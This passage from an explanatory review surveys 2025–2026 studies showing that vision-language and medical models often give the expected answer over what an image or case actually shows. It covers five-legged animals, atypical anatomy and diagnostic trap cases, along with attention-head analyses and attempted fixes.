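The 17% is an average over seven very different tasks. One consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51%, about what they would get by guessing. Without that task the average is 11%. Some of the other tasks are hard for reasons that have little to do with priors. The models scored 0.4% on car badges, which take up a small part of the picture, and 18% on shoe logos, which are larger. Counting the lines of a Go board with one extra line is tedious for people too, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. The models' perfect score on unaltered pictures doesn't prove that they can count these things, because a model that knows dogs have four legs can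 answer without looking at the legs.

The image encoders provide better evidence that the models could have done more. A simple classifier trained on the encoders' output reached 95% accuracy on the leg-counting pictures, so the encoders had captured the information about the extra leg before the language model processed the image.

For the seventh task, the researchers invented a pattern that no model could have memorised. They made grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell rises towards the middle, changed the number in one cell, and asked how many marks that cell held. Accuracy was 22%, and 56% of the wrong answers gave the number that would have fit the surrounding pattern. Evidently, the rest of the picture can mislead a model, as its training can.

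### CounterCount: sixteen models and 554 pairs of pictures

Alzahrani and colleagues designed CounterCount to reduce the effect of ordinary difficulty with counting. It contains 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, including dogs, aeroplanes and the Starbucks logo. For each pair, an image generator made a normal picture and then changed the number of one part while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. For example, a rabbit might gain two ears, or a car two wheels. People checked every pair.

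The 16 models were Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 (three sizes each), Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8; Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 (three sizes each); OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. All but the last two are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and inspect their internals. In the main test, the models chose among four numbers with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
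|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The human scores come from majority votes among 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds. Voting cancels out individual mistakes, so the scores somewhat overstate a typical person's accuracy, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of 48 points.

On the altered pictures, the models chose the normal count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time. The normal count therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with about a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Results were similar when the models wrote their own number, with the correct count given 46.8% of the time and the normal count 39.3%.

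A system with weak perception does best to fall back on the usual number. This weakens the argument by Alzahrani and her coauthors that if the models simply couldn't count, their errors would be spread over many numbers. There are signs of weak perception in the data. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Insects and other bugs, which tend to have many legs, were the hardest category, with 20% accuracy and a bias rate of 73%. The results for small counts are better evidence of an overweighted prior, as are measurements of attention inside the models. Qwen3-VL 8B directed 35% more attention to the parts in question when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and the difference for a small version of Gemma 3 was 20%.

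Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, but on altered ones it scored below Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). Accuracy on normal pictures is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses the picture. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in standard tests when they gradually blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks until no outlines remained. On RePOPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of the unchanged answers were correct.

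*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond counting with PriVE-Bench, a set of paired normal and altered pictures. It also covers missing object parts, altered fashion logos, oddly coloured everyday objects and brain scans with mismatched regions. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78% on the normal pictures and 47% on the altered ones. In 51% of the altered cases it gave the answer that fit its prior, and in only 2% it gave an unclear or different answer, so it rarely signalled any doubt. GPT-5 may do better in everyday use, because the test prompts mentioned what is normal before asking about the picture.

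### Missing parts are harder than extra ones

In CounterCount, models gave the normal count for 64–67% of the pictures from which the generator had removed something, such as a dog's fourth leg, and for 22–36% of those to which it had added something, such as two extra tails. Models also did worse on removals in the patterned grids of Vo and colleagues, where accuracy was 17% when a cell had lost a mark and 28% when it had gained one or had one replaced by another shape.

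Alzahrani and her coauthors suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook, and Bayes' rule gives a possible reason. Suppose that one dog in 1,000 has three legs, and that a quarter of the photographs of four-legged dogs show only three because one leg is behind another. Seeing three legs is then only four times as probable for a three-legged dog as for a four-legged one, so the probability that the dog has three legs is still only 0.4%. A hidden leg can't explain a photograph that shows five. A model trained on many ordinary photographs would therefore learn that a part it can't find is usually still there.

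That lesson misleads the model here, because the edited region is in full view in every CounterCount picture, and people rarely got it wrong. A model that follows the lesson has either failed to detect that nothing is hiding the leg or failed to use that information. The bias rates alone aren't enough to tell which. They suggest that a test using only added parts will underestimate the problem in cases where the rare condition is that something is missing, as with some rare anatomy in medical scans.

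The extra legs in the study by Vo and his coauthors fooled models far more often than the additions in CounterCount did. Vo's study used older models, asked them to write the number, and always added a single leg. CounterCount includes larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads, which are presumably harder to miss.

### How a model weighs the picture against the prior

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) measured what determines whether a model follows its prior or the picture. They gave models a picture with an unfinished sentence about it. One sentence was about what was sitting on a pirate's shoulder, where a model expects a parrot but the picture shows an eagle. They used a case only if the model chose the expected answer without the picture, so that the picture always conflicted with the model's own prior.

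Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. The difference between two words' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Vankadaru and DuTell define the *margin* as the logit of the answer that matches the picture ("eagle") minus the logit of the answer that matches the prior ("parrot"). A margin of 0 means that the two answers are equally probable, and a margin of 2 means that "eagle" is about 7.4 times as probable as "parrot". When the margin is positive, they say that the image wins.

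They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this equation to the results for each of eleven open models:

logit P(image wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

Here P is the probability that the model's answer follows the image rather than the prior, and logit P is the logarithm of the odds, P ÷ (1 − P). The clarity of the picture, τ, is 1 for an untouched picture and 1 ÷ (1 + σ²) for one with a blur of width σ, with a similar formula for noise. The strength of the prior, π, is the margin in favour of the expected answer when the model has no picture, minus the average margin over all cases. The weights a and b measure how much clarity and prior strength matter, and c sets the odds for a sharp picture and a prior of average strength.

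For LLaVA-1.5, one of the models, a was 0.31 and b was 0.22. If c is 1, the model follows a sharp image over its prior 73% of the time, which is about the rate it achieved. A blur with σ = 10 lowers log τ from 0 to −4.6 and reduces that figure to 39%. If the image stays sharp but the prior is 2 logits stronger than average, the figure is 64%. With both the blur and the stronger prior, it is 30%.

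Both weights were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models. In the other, Gemma 3, only b lacked clear evidence of being above zero. The two effects also add, so a strong prior lowers the log odds of the answer that matches the image by the same amount whether the picture is sharp or blurred. Bayes' rule has the same form, since taking logarithms turns prior odds times likelihood ratio into a sum. This match doesn't show that the models weigh the prior and the image correctly, which Vankadaru and DuTell did not test.

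The equation also predicts individual answers poorly. On cases held back from the fitting, clarity and prior strength together explained only 3–10% of the deviance, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from what happened. Given one case where the answer followed the image and one where it didn't, the equation ranks them correctly 60–71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be partly because τ describes only the blur, so it has the same value for a large eagle in the middle of the picture and a small one in the corner, although the large one is much better evidence.

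The evidence is mostly in the object that contradicts the prior. Blurring only the eagle, or the corresponding object in the other pictures, lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, which cuts the odds of the picture's answer by a factor of roughly two to seven. Greying out an equally large area elsewhere changed the margin by at most 0.13 logits. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the whole picture and then restored only the object, the models gave the picture's answer 10 to 35 percentage points more often. Newer commercial models behave similarly. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon kept the picture's answer in 83–91% of cases when shown only a crop of the object, and in 30–51% when shown a random crop of the same size.

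Sharpening an already clear object or raising its contrast did not make any of the nine models tested follow the image more often, contrary to what Vankadaru and DuTell had predicted. If weak perception of the object were the main problem with the sharp pictures, a clearer object should have helped with at least some of them. Of the 19 predictions they registered beforehand, only two held in every model and seven failed outright, so the details deserve more caution than the overall pattern.

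### The parts of the network that carry the evidence

These networks process a picture and a question in a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one position to another, for example from a patch of the picture to the position where the answer will appear. To find where in the network evidence about the object reaches the answer position, Vankadaru and DuTell replaced a model's internal activity, one band of layers at a time, with its activity for a grey copy of the same picture. In all eleven models, the evidence reached the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network.

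They then picked out the 20 attention heads that shift the model most strongly towards the answer shown in the picture. Disabling these heads reversed 4–25% of the decisions that had matched the image in seven of the eight types of network they studied, compared with at most 6.5% for random sets of heads. The same heads also carry the visual evidence when picture and prior agree. The model therefore seems to process a five-legged dog through the same pathway as any other picture, even when the prior prevails, rather than through a special mechanism for resolving conflicts.

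In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used Visual CounterFact, which includes 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked five models what colour the object was in the picture and what colour it usually is. They then searched for attention heads that made the difference between the two answers, and found that 2.5–4.8% of all heads had a strong effect. When they switched off the heads that promoted the requested answer, 68–96% of the correct answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture changed. They conclude that these models report what is in the picture by default and need a small set of heads to bring in what they know.

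That seems to contradict the results for five-legged dogs, where the models relied on the prior by default. The difference comes partly from the question. When Lietzow and his coauthors asked what is usually true, the prior gave the right answer, and the heads they found were helping the models follow an instruction. The models often made the opposite mistake. When shown a blue strawberry, they named the usual colour only 18–56% of the time and otherwise answered "blue". The same heads may well cause errors when nobody asks for the usual answer, but the experiment tested colours and strange scenes rather than counts, so it doesn't establish that switching them off would make a model count the fifth leg.

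The kind of visual evidence also affects how often these models are right. Asked about an object's colour in the image, they were right at least 86% of the time, even for miscoloured objects. In the sentences about eagles and parrots, they followed the image in 64–82% of cases. With the extra legs in the study by Vo and his coauthors, they were right only 2% of the time, and 94% of their errors were the usual count. A colour covers the whole object and is easy to extract, but to count legs the model must find each one and keep track of them. The same prior may therefore be harmless for one question and decisive for another, depending on how strong the visual evidence still is when the model answers.

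The studies agree well on where the decision happens. Lietzow and coauthors place it in a range of layers starting 52–76% of the way through the network. Zhou and coauthors used 197 picture pairs from the collection by Vo and colleagues. They found that changes in the count readable inside the model start to go along with changes in its answer 59–77% of the way through. Their smallest model answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures and gave the same answer to the altered version of 131 of them. The sharp jump in influence at this model's layer 27 came almost entirely from the attention step, which fits the idea that attention heads copying evidence to the answer are the bottleneck.

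### Whether repeated answers are locked to the prior

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, used this to find out how firmly the prior holds. For each altered picture they collected eight answers with written reasoning, and computed

prior-lock@k = average over pictures of C(p, k) ÷ C(8, k)

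where p is the number of the eight answers that match the prior, and C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from p. The ratio is the chance that k answers drawn from the eight all match the prior. If six of the eight do, prior-lock is 75% at k = 1, 54% at k = 2 and 0 at k = 8. If all eight do, it is 100% throughout. At k = 8 the measure therefore counts only pictures for which the model never gave any other answer.

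In three models, prior-lock fell by 14–18 points and the chance of at least one correct answer rose by 15–22 points as the number of answers (k) increased from 1 to 8. In one example, a chair floats above a table. Seven of the eight answers placed the chair on the floor, and one mentioned that its legs touched nothing.

Ling and her coauthors infer that perception is not the bottleneck. The measure shows that the right answer is available to these models, which suggests that the prior has not ruled it out. It is weaker evidence that they perceived the chair correctly, because the questions were multiple-choice, and a model guessing at random among four options would include the right one in eight attempts 90% of the time. Many pictures also remain locked despite the drop in prior-lock. Such models gave the prior's answer to roughly 40% of the questions in this benchmark, so for perhaps a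 quarter of the pictures all eight answers probably agreed with the prior. Repeating a question and comparing the answers can expose uncertainty, but in those cases it would only make a wrong answer look more reliable.

### Warnings, longer reasoning and other repairs

Researchers have tried to fix the problem by changing the question, the picture or the network. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) got the largest gain from changing the question by putting solved examples before it, in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. The table lists gains on altered pictures. The tests used different pictures and models, so only large differences between rows mean much.

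| Repair | Tested by | Result on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that counts may be unrealistic | Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | +4.3 points |
| Reasoning before answering | Alzahrani and colleagues, 4 models | +3.8 points |
| Blurring all but the counted parts | Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | +4.3 points |
| Removing or changing the background | Vo and colleagues, 5 models | +21.1 points |
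| Directing attention to the counted parts | Alzahrani and colleagues, 14 models | +3.3 points |
| Amplifying 20 attention heads | Vankadaru and DuTell, 9 models | Reversed 12–33% of decisions the prior had won |
| 16 solved examples in the prompt | Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 points |
| Retraining on text alone | Ling and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 8B | +13.6 points |

The warning told models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. This should weaken a model's prior that a picture is normal. If a model took the warning to mean that half of the pictures were altered, its prior odds of an altered picture would rise from something like 1:999 to 1:1, and a likelihood ratio of just 50 would then make the altered count 98% probable. But accuracy rose only to 53.8%. Either the warning didn't weaken the models' prior much, or the evidence reaching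 the answer was very weak. The warning did little harm on normal pictures. Vo and his coauthors also asked models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image, which brought marginal gains.

Longer reasoning has mixed effects. In the tests by Vo and his coauthors, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell, while the share of answers that matched the prior kept falling. Models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, so the later decline in accuracy needn't mean that the extra reasoning did harm. OpenAI's o3 didn't reason at all on 36% of the questions, and o4-mini, when given tools for cropping and zooming, used them on only 30%. Ling and her coauthors found that models can also invent visual details in their reasoning to support the expected answer, such as the legs of the floating chair resting on a rug. These details make the error more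 convincing to a reader, who may take them as proof that the model has looked at the picture.

### Why blurring the surroundings can help

Blurring the eagle made models more likely to answer "parrot", but blurring everything except the counted parts made them slightly more accurate. In the fitted equation, blurring the contradicting object lowers τ, the clarity of the evidence. Blurring the surroundings can instead lower π, the strength of the prior, because a model that can't recognize the animal as a dog has less basis for answering "four legs".

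This works only if the prior comes from the surroundings, as it seems to in CounterCount. When Alzahrani and her coauthors replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy and bias hardly changed, so the models must have been recognising the subject in the picture. In Vankadaru and DuTell's tests, the unfinished sentence produced the expected answer even without a picture. Blurring the scene around the eagle could not remove that expectation, which probably explains why edits elsewhere in the picture had so little effect.

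The gain from blurring suggests that the models relied too heavily on the prior, because blurring did not make the counted parts any clearer. The gain was small, perhaps because the models could still recognize an animal from the shape of a leg or a feather. The larger gain from removing backgrounds is harder to interpret. Vo and his coauthors isolated the animals and logos from their scenes, and redrew or simplified the flags, boards and grids, which may have made some of them easier to count. The bias rate fell by 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21, so many answers that no longer followed the prior were still wrong. Those errors seem to come from weak perception that the prior had hidden.

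Cropping or enlarging the important part of a picture does not reliably help. Cropping to the contradicting object made eight of the nine models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested less likely to follow the image over their prior knowledge. Sun and colleagues tried crops and enlarged views of the altered region across all their categories. The better of the two raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, but had almost no effect or lowered accuracy in six open-weight models. For counting, enlarged views lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average. To count legs, a model needs to see which ones belong to the same animal, and a tight crop may remove that information. Placing the normal picture beside the altered one worked somewhat better, raising accuracy in seven of the eight models, including by 7.8 points for GPT-5, but in practice no normal version is available.

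### Changing the network

Two of the repairs leave the picture unchanged and strengthen its influence inside the model. Alzahrani and her coauthors doubled or tripled the weight that selected attention heads gave to the counted parts. Since this adds no information, the 3.3-point gain suggests that the models had evidence they weren't using. But the method relied on boxes that people had drawn around the right parts, and the researchers reported the best of twelve settings for each model, so users would probably see a smaller gain.

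Vankadaru and DuTell took the 20 attention heads that carry the picture's evidence and tripled each one's deviation from its average output. Where this reversed a decision, the model had the evidence but the prior had outweighed it. In at least two thirds of cases the decision didn't change, and there the evidence may have been too weak to begin with or may have travelled by other routes. On a second set of pictures, amplifying the chosen heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of nine models, and it lost more correct answers than the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

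Retraining changes the prior's influence more thoroughly. Ling and her coauthors wrote descriptions of scenes that contradicted the model's strong expectations, such as a strawberry with pink flesh, and trained the model to answer questions from the descriptions instead of from those expectations. The training used no pictures and left the image encoder unchanged, yet accuracy on altered pictures rose from 67% to 80% and the bias rate fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. Scores on ordinary visual tests moved by no more than 0.3 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that the model had been giving its prior too much weight, since text alone could hardly have taught it to extract visual details it had been missing.

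### Worked examples, and where they stop helping

Wang and her coauthors used example pictures from the same task, each with a question and the right answer. Where possible, half the pictures were normal and half altered, and the different answers appeared equally often, so a model couldn't improve just by learning which answer was common. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on normal ones. If the examples had mainly taught the format of the answers, the two gains should have been about equal. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions gained much less, and shuffling the answers in their examples made little difference to their results, so they were barely using the examples' content.

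This result may mean that the examples replace the prior. Eight of the sixteen examples show altered animals, which is evidence that altered animals are common in this setting. That expectation suits a test full of altered pictures but would be wrong for an album of ordinary dog photos. Results for counting suggest that the examples do hurt performance on normal animals, since the same model gained 29 points on altered animals but lost 6 on normal ones.

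The examples also shifted the models' attention away from patches labelled internally with the animal's name, such as "peacock", and towards patches labelled as legs. To test whether the name patches were causing errors, the researchers blocked them without giving any examples. Gemma 4 31B's counting accuracy, over normal and altered animals together, rose from 41% to 59%, while blocking the same number of random patches had a smaller effect. Much as with the blurred surroundings, hiding what identified the animal reduced the influence of its usual leg count.

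Vo and his coauthors had also tried examples, including pumas with five legs, and found that they didn't help. Some models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and different mixes of examples, and either difference could explain why their results disagreed.

Examples helped less when the altered animal had four or five legs than when it had fewer. To test whether examples could improve counting itself, Wang and her coauthors used plain shapes in groups of 8 to 16. The models have no prior about how many shapes to expect, so their errors on this test come from weak perception. The gains from examples were erratic, and for groups of 10 and 15 the models did worse with examples than without.

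## Medical models and patients who differ from the textbook

Some people naturally have anatomy that conflicts with a medical model's priors. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at their lower ends. About one in 10,000 has situs inversus, in which the organs are mirrored and the heart is on the right. A doctor who overlooks such a variant may plan the wrong treatment or miss a related illness.

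### AdversarialAnatomyBench

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdversarialAnatomyBench, a test built from real images of such variants. It has 100 images of atypical anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, from seven types of imaging: X-ray, CT, MRI, magnetic resonance angiography (which shows blood vessels), ultrasound, fluoroscopy (live X-ray) and ordinary photographs. Each atypical image is paired with a typical one, and the same question is asked about both, such as how many fingers there are or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. A model that ignored the images and always gave the textbook answer would score 100% on the typical images and 0% on the atypical ones.

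Average accuracy across 25 vision-language models, four of them built for medicine, fell from 71% on typical images to 28% on atypical ones. Three medical students with little experience of radiology answered the same questions, and their accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 83.0%, so most of the variants were visible to someone with modest training.

| | Typical images | Atypical images | Bias rate |
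|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (average of three) | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on typical images but among the lowest on atypical ones. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, scored 26 points higher than Gemma 3 on typical anatomy but 4 points lower on atypical anatomy, so its medical training may have taught it what the normal answer is more than how to read the image.

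GPT-5 got every image wrong for 16 of the 34 variants. Some variants have only a few images, so each variant's score is rough, but the failures extend well beyond fingers and kidneys. Lowering the resolution and contrast of all the images left the gap between typical and atypical images about the same, so the atypical images were probably not just of poorer quality.

### Textbook answers, given without doubt

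When a hand or foot had extra digits, the models answered "five" in 74% of cases. They reported two kidneys in 96% of cases where the patient had a single fused kidney, and two ureters (the tubes from the kidneys to the bladder) in 84% of cases where the patient had more. These counts are better evidence of a prior than the overall bias rates, which include questions with only two possible answers, such as left or right. On those questions, every wrong answer about an atypical image is the textbook one, whereas a model that miscounts six fingers could also answer four or seven.

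Mayer and colleagues also repeated the test with a sentence telling the models that they could answer "Unsure". Frontier models gave that answer for 2.5% of the atypical images and 3.1% of the typical ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never gave it. Nearly all the mistakes were therefore confident errors. The models answered "Unsure" slightly less often on the atypical images, which they found harder, so the answer did not help identify the cases where they were more likely to be wrong.

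When asked directly whether an image showed anything atypical, most models had the opposite problem and flagged the majority of both typical and atypical images. Their explanations rarely named the variant. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but named the right variant in only 34.1% of the atypical images it flagged. Some of the other flags may have been correct, because the researchers had checked the typical images only for the feature in question.

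### Larger models, better prompts and longer reasoning

A larger model helped very little. Increasing Qwen3-VL from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy from 71% to 78% on typical images and from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical ones.

Prompts worked somewhat better. A reminder that the image might show rare cases or non-standard anatomy raised accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 points in seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 points in the eighth. Telling models to ignore population biases didn't help. The researchers tried nine more prompts on three models, including one that asked for reasoning in German in case the expectations were tied to English. None closed the gap, and neither did showing the models one typical and one atypical example with the right answers.

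Longer reasoning made no consistent difference to accuracy on atypical images. Across three levels of effort, the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed by only 1 to 4 points, and sometimes fell with more effort. This would make sense if the models never extracted the sixth finger from the image, since further reasoning could not then recover it.

### Whether the models see the variant

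To check for weak perception, Mayer and colleagues had two models draw a box around each item to be counted, such as a finger or kidney. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes for 83.7% of the typical images and 9.9% of the atypical ones. For 73.6% of the atypical images, it drew the textbook number. The researchers take this as a sign that the failure arises before the model puts its answer into words. But a general-purpose model writes the positions of its boxes as text, so an expectation of five fingers could also determine how many boxes it writes.

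They also compared the image encoders' output for the two sets of images. For nine of the ten most common questions, the closest pair of a typical and an atypical image was more alike than two typical images usually are. This comparison is lenient because it sets the closest pair against a mid-range one, and averaging over the whole image can hide a detail as small as a finger. The earlier tests with five-legged animals included a more direct check, a classifier that could recover the leg count from the encoders' output. Without a similar check for anatomy, weak perception remains plausible but unproven.

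Another experiment shows how easily a text hint can outweigh these images. The researchers told three models that the image was likely to show atypical anatomy, named an atypical answer, and asked them to answer differently only if they had direct visual evidence. The hint was correct for atypical images, so GPT-5's rise in accuracy on them from 44% to 95% shows little more than that it accepted the hint. The typical images are more informative because the hint was wrong for them. GPT-5's accuracy on these fell from 80% to 42%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 43%. If "likely" means 90%, a model should reject the hint when the image favours the normal answer by more than 9 to 1. Either the models extracted weaker evidence than that from clear images of normal anatomy, or they deferred to the prompt. A mistaken line in a patient's hospital notes could have the same effect.

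### When the expected answer is the cautious one

Models can have priors about what to recommend as well as about anatomy. For 70 of the images, Mayer and colleagues wrote questions about what a doctor should do. One image was an ultrasound from a pregnancy with twins or triplets, and the question was whether a single newborn resuscitation team would be enough at the birth. GPT-5 answered correctly for 88.6% of the atypical images and only 22.9% of the typical ones, the reverse of its earlier results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick showed the same reversal.

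The models had not become better at recognising twins. They tended to choose the cautious answer whatever the image showed, sometimes inventing findings to justify it. That answer was right for atypical anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy, so always choosing it would have averaged 50% over the two halves of the test. GPT-5 averaged 56%. Anyone who had tested it only on the atypical patients would have concluded that it handled them well.

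Mercor (2026), a company that supplies training and test data to AI developers, reports something similar in newer models. It gave several models the same heart trace five times each. In every run, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash reported the raised line that marks a major heart attack, though it wasn't there, and recommended emergency treatment. Claude Opus 4.7 also reported that sign every time. The evidence is a single trace on a company's blog, but it suggests that models in early 2026 could still report a well-known pattern that an image didn't contain.

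Almost all the models in AdversarialAnatomyBench date from 2025, and the other evidence on medical images is only partly newer. Sun and colleagues altered brain scans so that their regions no longer matched. GPT-5 was right on 60.8% of the normal scans and 31.5% of the altered ones, and it gave the answer its prior favors on 66.3% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 47.6% of the normal scans and 41.5% of the altered ones. Since it was wrong on about half of the normal scans, it probably has trouble reading scans at all, so its errors on the altered ones are weaker evidence about its prior. In November 2026, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* reported that models can keep giving the same answer about a lesion after it has been erased from the image. This is a different problem from software that removes a lesion before anyone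 reads the scan.

### The Einstellung effect in written cases

In a written case, the model receives every word and has no image to interpret, but it can still fail to use the one detail that matters. People do this too, as in the *Einstellung effect*, where a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins described it in 1942, using puzzles about measuring water with three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, one can measure 100 units by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles of this kind, many people use the same method to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. The method works, but they overlook the simpler solution of filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3.

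In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in medical diagnosis with 5,383 pairs of written cases. They started from a large collection of simulated patients covering 49 diseases and kept those whose true disease was almost tied in probability with its closest rival. Each original is a control case. To make the matching trap case, a language model found the detail that best separated the two diseases and replaced it with one that fits the rival, leaving everything else the same. A pair stayed in the test only if at least two of three AI models agreed that the trap case pointed to the rival disease. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%.

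In one control case, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He and a relative have each had a collapsed lung before, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The trap case keeps the family history but changes his own history to a clot in a deep vein, which makes it more likely that a clot has now travelled to his lungs. The model again answered "collapsed lung".

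The main measure is the *bias trap rate*, which is the share of pairs with a correctly diagnosed control case in which the system gave the same diagnosis for the trap case. The researchers tested 15 language models and two systems in which several copies of a model work together. The table, derived from the published figures, splits each system's results on the trap cases into three outcomes.

| | Control cases right | Then solved the trap | Then kept the old diagnosis | Then gave a third diagnosis |
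|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 16% | 66% | 18% |

Even the best models solved only about half of the control cases, probably because the researchers had chosen patients with two almost equally likely diseases. This makes the results on the trap cases more striking, because when two diagnoses are nearly level, one strong detail in favour of the rival should be enough to decide between them.

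Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that stronger models have stronger priors and therefore overlook contrary evidence more often. The table supports this only in part. GPT-5 had a higher bias trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the much smaller Qwen3-32B, but when they had the control case right, all three solved the trap equally often. When they got the trap wrong, GPT-5 mostly repeated its diagnosis from the control case, while the other two more often gave a third disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the argument better, since it did well on the control cases but solved fewer of the traps.

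### Three ways to lose the decisive detail

The researchers read the written reasoning of three models to see how they handled the key evidence, and sorted the failures into three types. In *blindness*, the model never mentions the evidence. In *underthinking*, it mentions the evidence but doesn't follow through on its implications. In *overthinking*, it explains the evidence away, for instance by inventing a mechanism that makes the old clot fit a collapsed lung. For GPT-5, the shares were about 35%, 43% and 22%. The paper gives the last two as shares of the cases where the model mentioned the evidence, but the three add up to 100%, so they are probably all shares of its total errors.

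Underthinking looks like an overweighted prior, and overthinking resembles the hollow-face illusion, in which the face seems to turn as the viewer walks past. Blindness is harder to classify. It looks like weak perception, but the model did receive the words, and a detail missing from its written reasoning may still have been present in its internal activity. GPT-5 itself sorted the cases into these categories, and people checked a subset.

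To repair the problem, Chen, Zhu and colleagues built a system called ECR-Agent around Qwen3-32B. It lists five candidate diagnoses and separately records each finding as present, absent or not mentioned, so that the first impression can't filter the facts. Next it searches the medical literature for evidence that would tell the candidates apart, and asks what each disease should have caused that the patient doesn't have. Each candidate then gets a score:

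score = a × matching findings − b × conflicting findings − c × expected findings that are missing

The weights a, b and c are fixed in advance. The model bases its final choice on the scores, its first impression and similar past cases.

ECR-Agent solved 69% of the control cases, compared with 40% for Qwen3-32B alone, and its bias trap rate was 34% instead of 43%. Much of the gain seems to come from better diagnosis in general. Among pairs where the system solved the control case, the share in which it also solved the trap rose only from 29% to 35%. A system in which several copies of the same model debate the case also reached 35%, though it solved fewer control cases than ECR-Agent, and those may have been the easier ones. ECR-Agent had also learned from 853 training cases drawn from the same simulated patients, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, while the other systems had no such training.

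### Questions that punish the usual answer

For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which the usual response is wrong. Some combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the familiar conclusion. In one, a patient taking blood thinners seems to have a brain bleed but was born without a brain. In others, a test result is just past the usual threshold for treatment, but that threshold doesn't apply to the patient. About half the questions offer gathering more information as an option, which is sometimes the right choice. A new medical graduate should know enough to answer all of them.

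Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. One question involved an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. The usual response to an unreliable reading is to measure again, and o1 proposed doing so on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

To measure confidence, Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days so that no two prompts were identical. If a model gave the same answer 14 times out of 15, they treated it as 93% confident. They then calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. A wrong answer scores 0.86 at 93% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. All the leading models were overconfident, and the smaller ones were more so.

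On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians also chose a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those 20 and reliably wrong on eight. It often did better than the physicians by taking literally a condition that they had skipped over.

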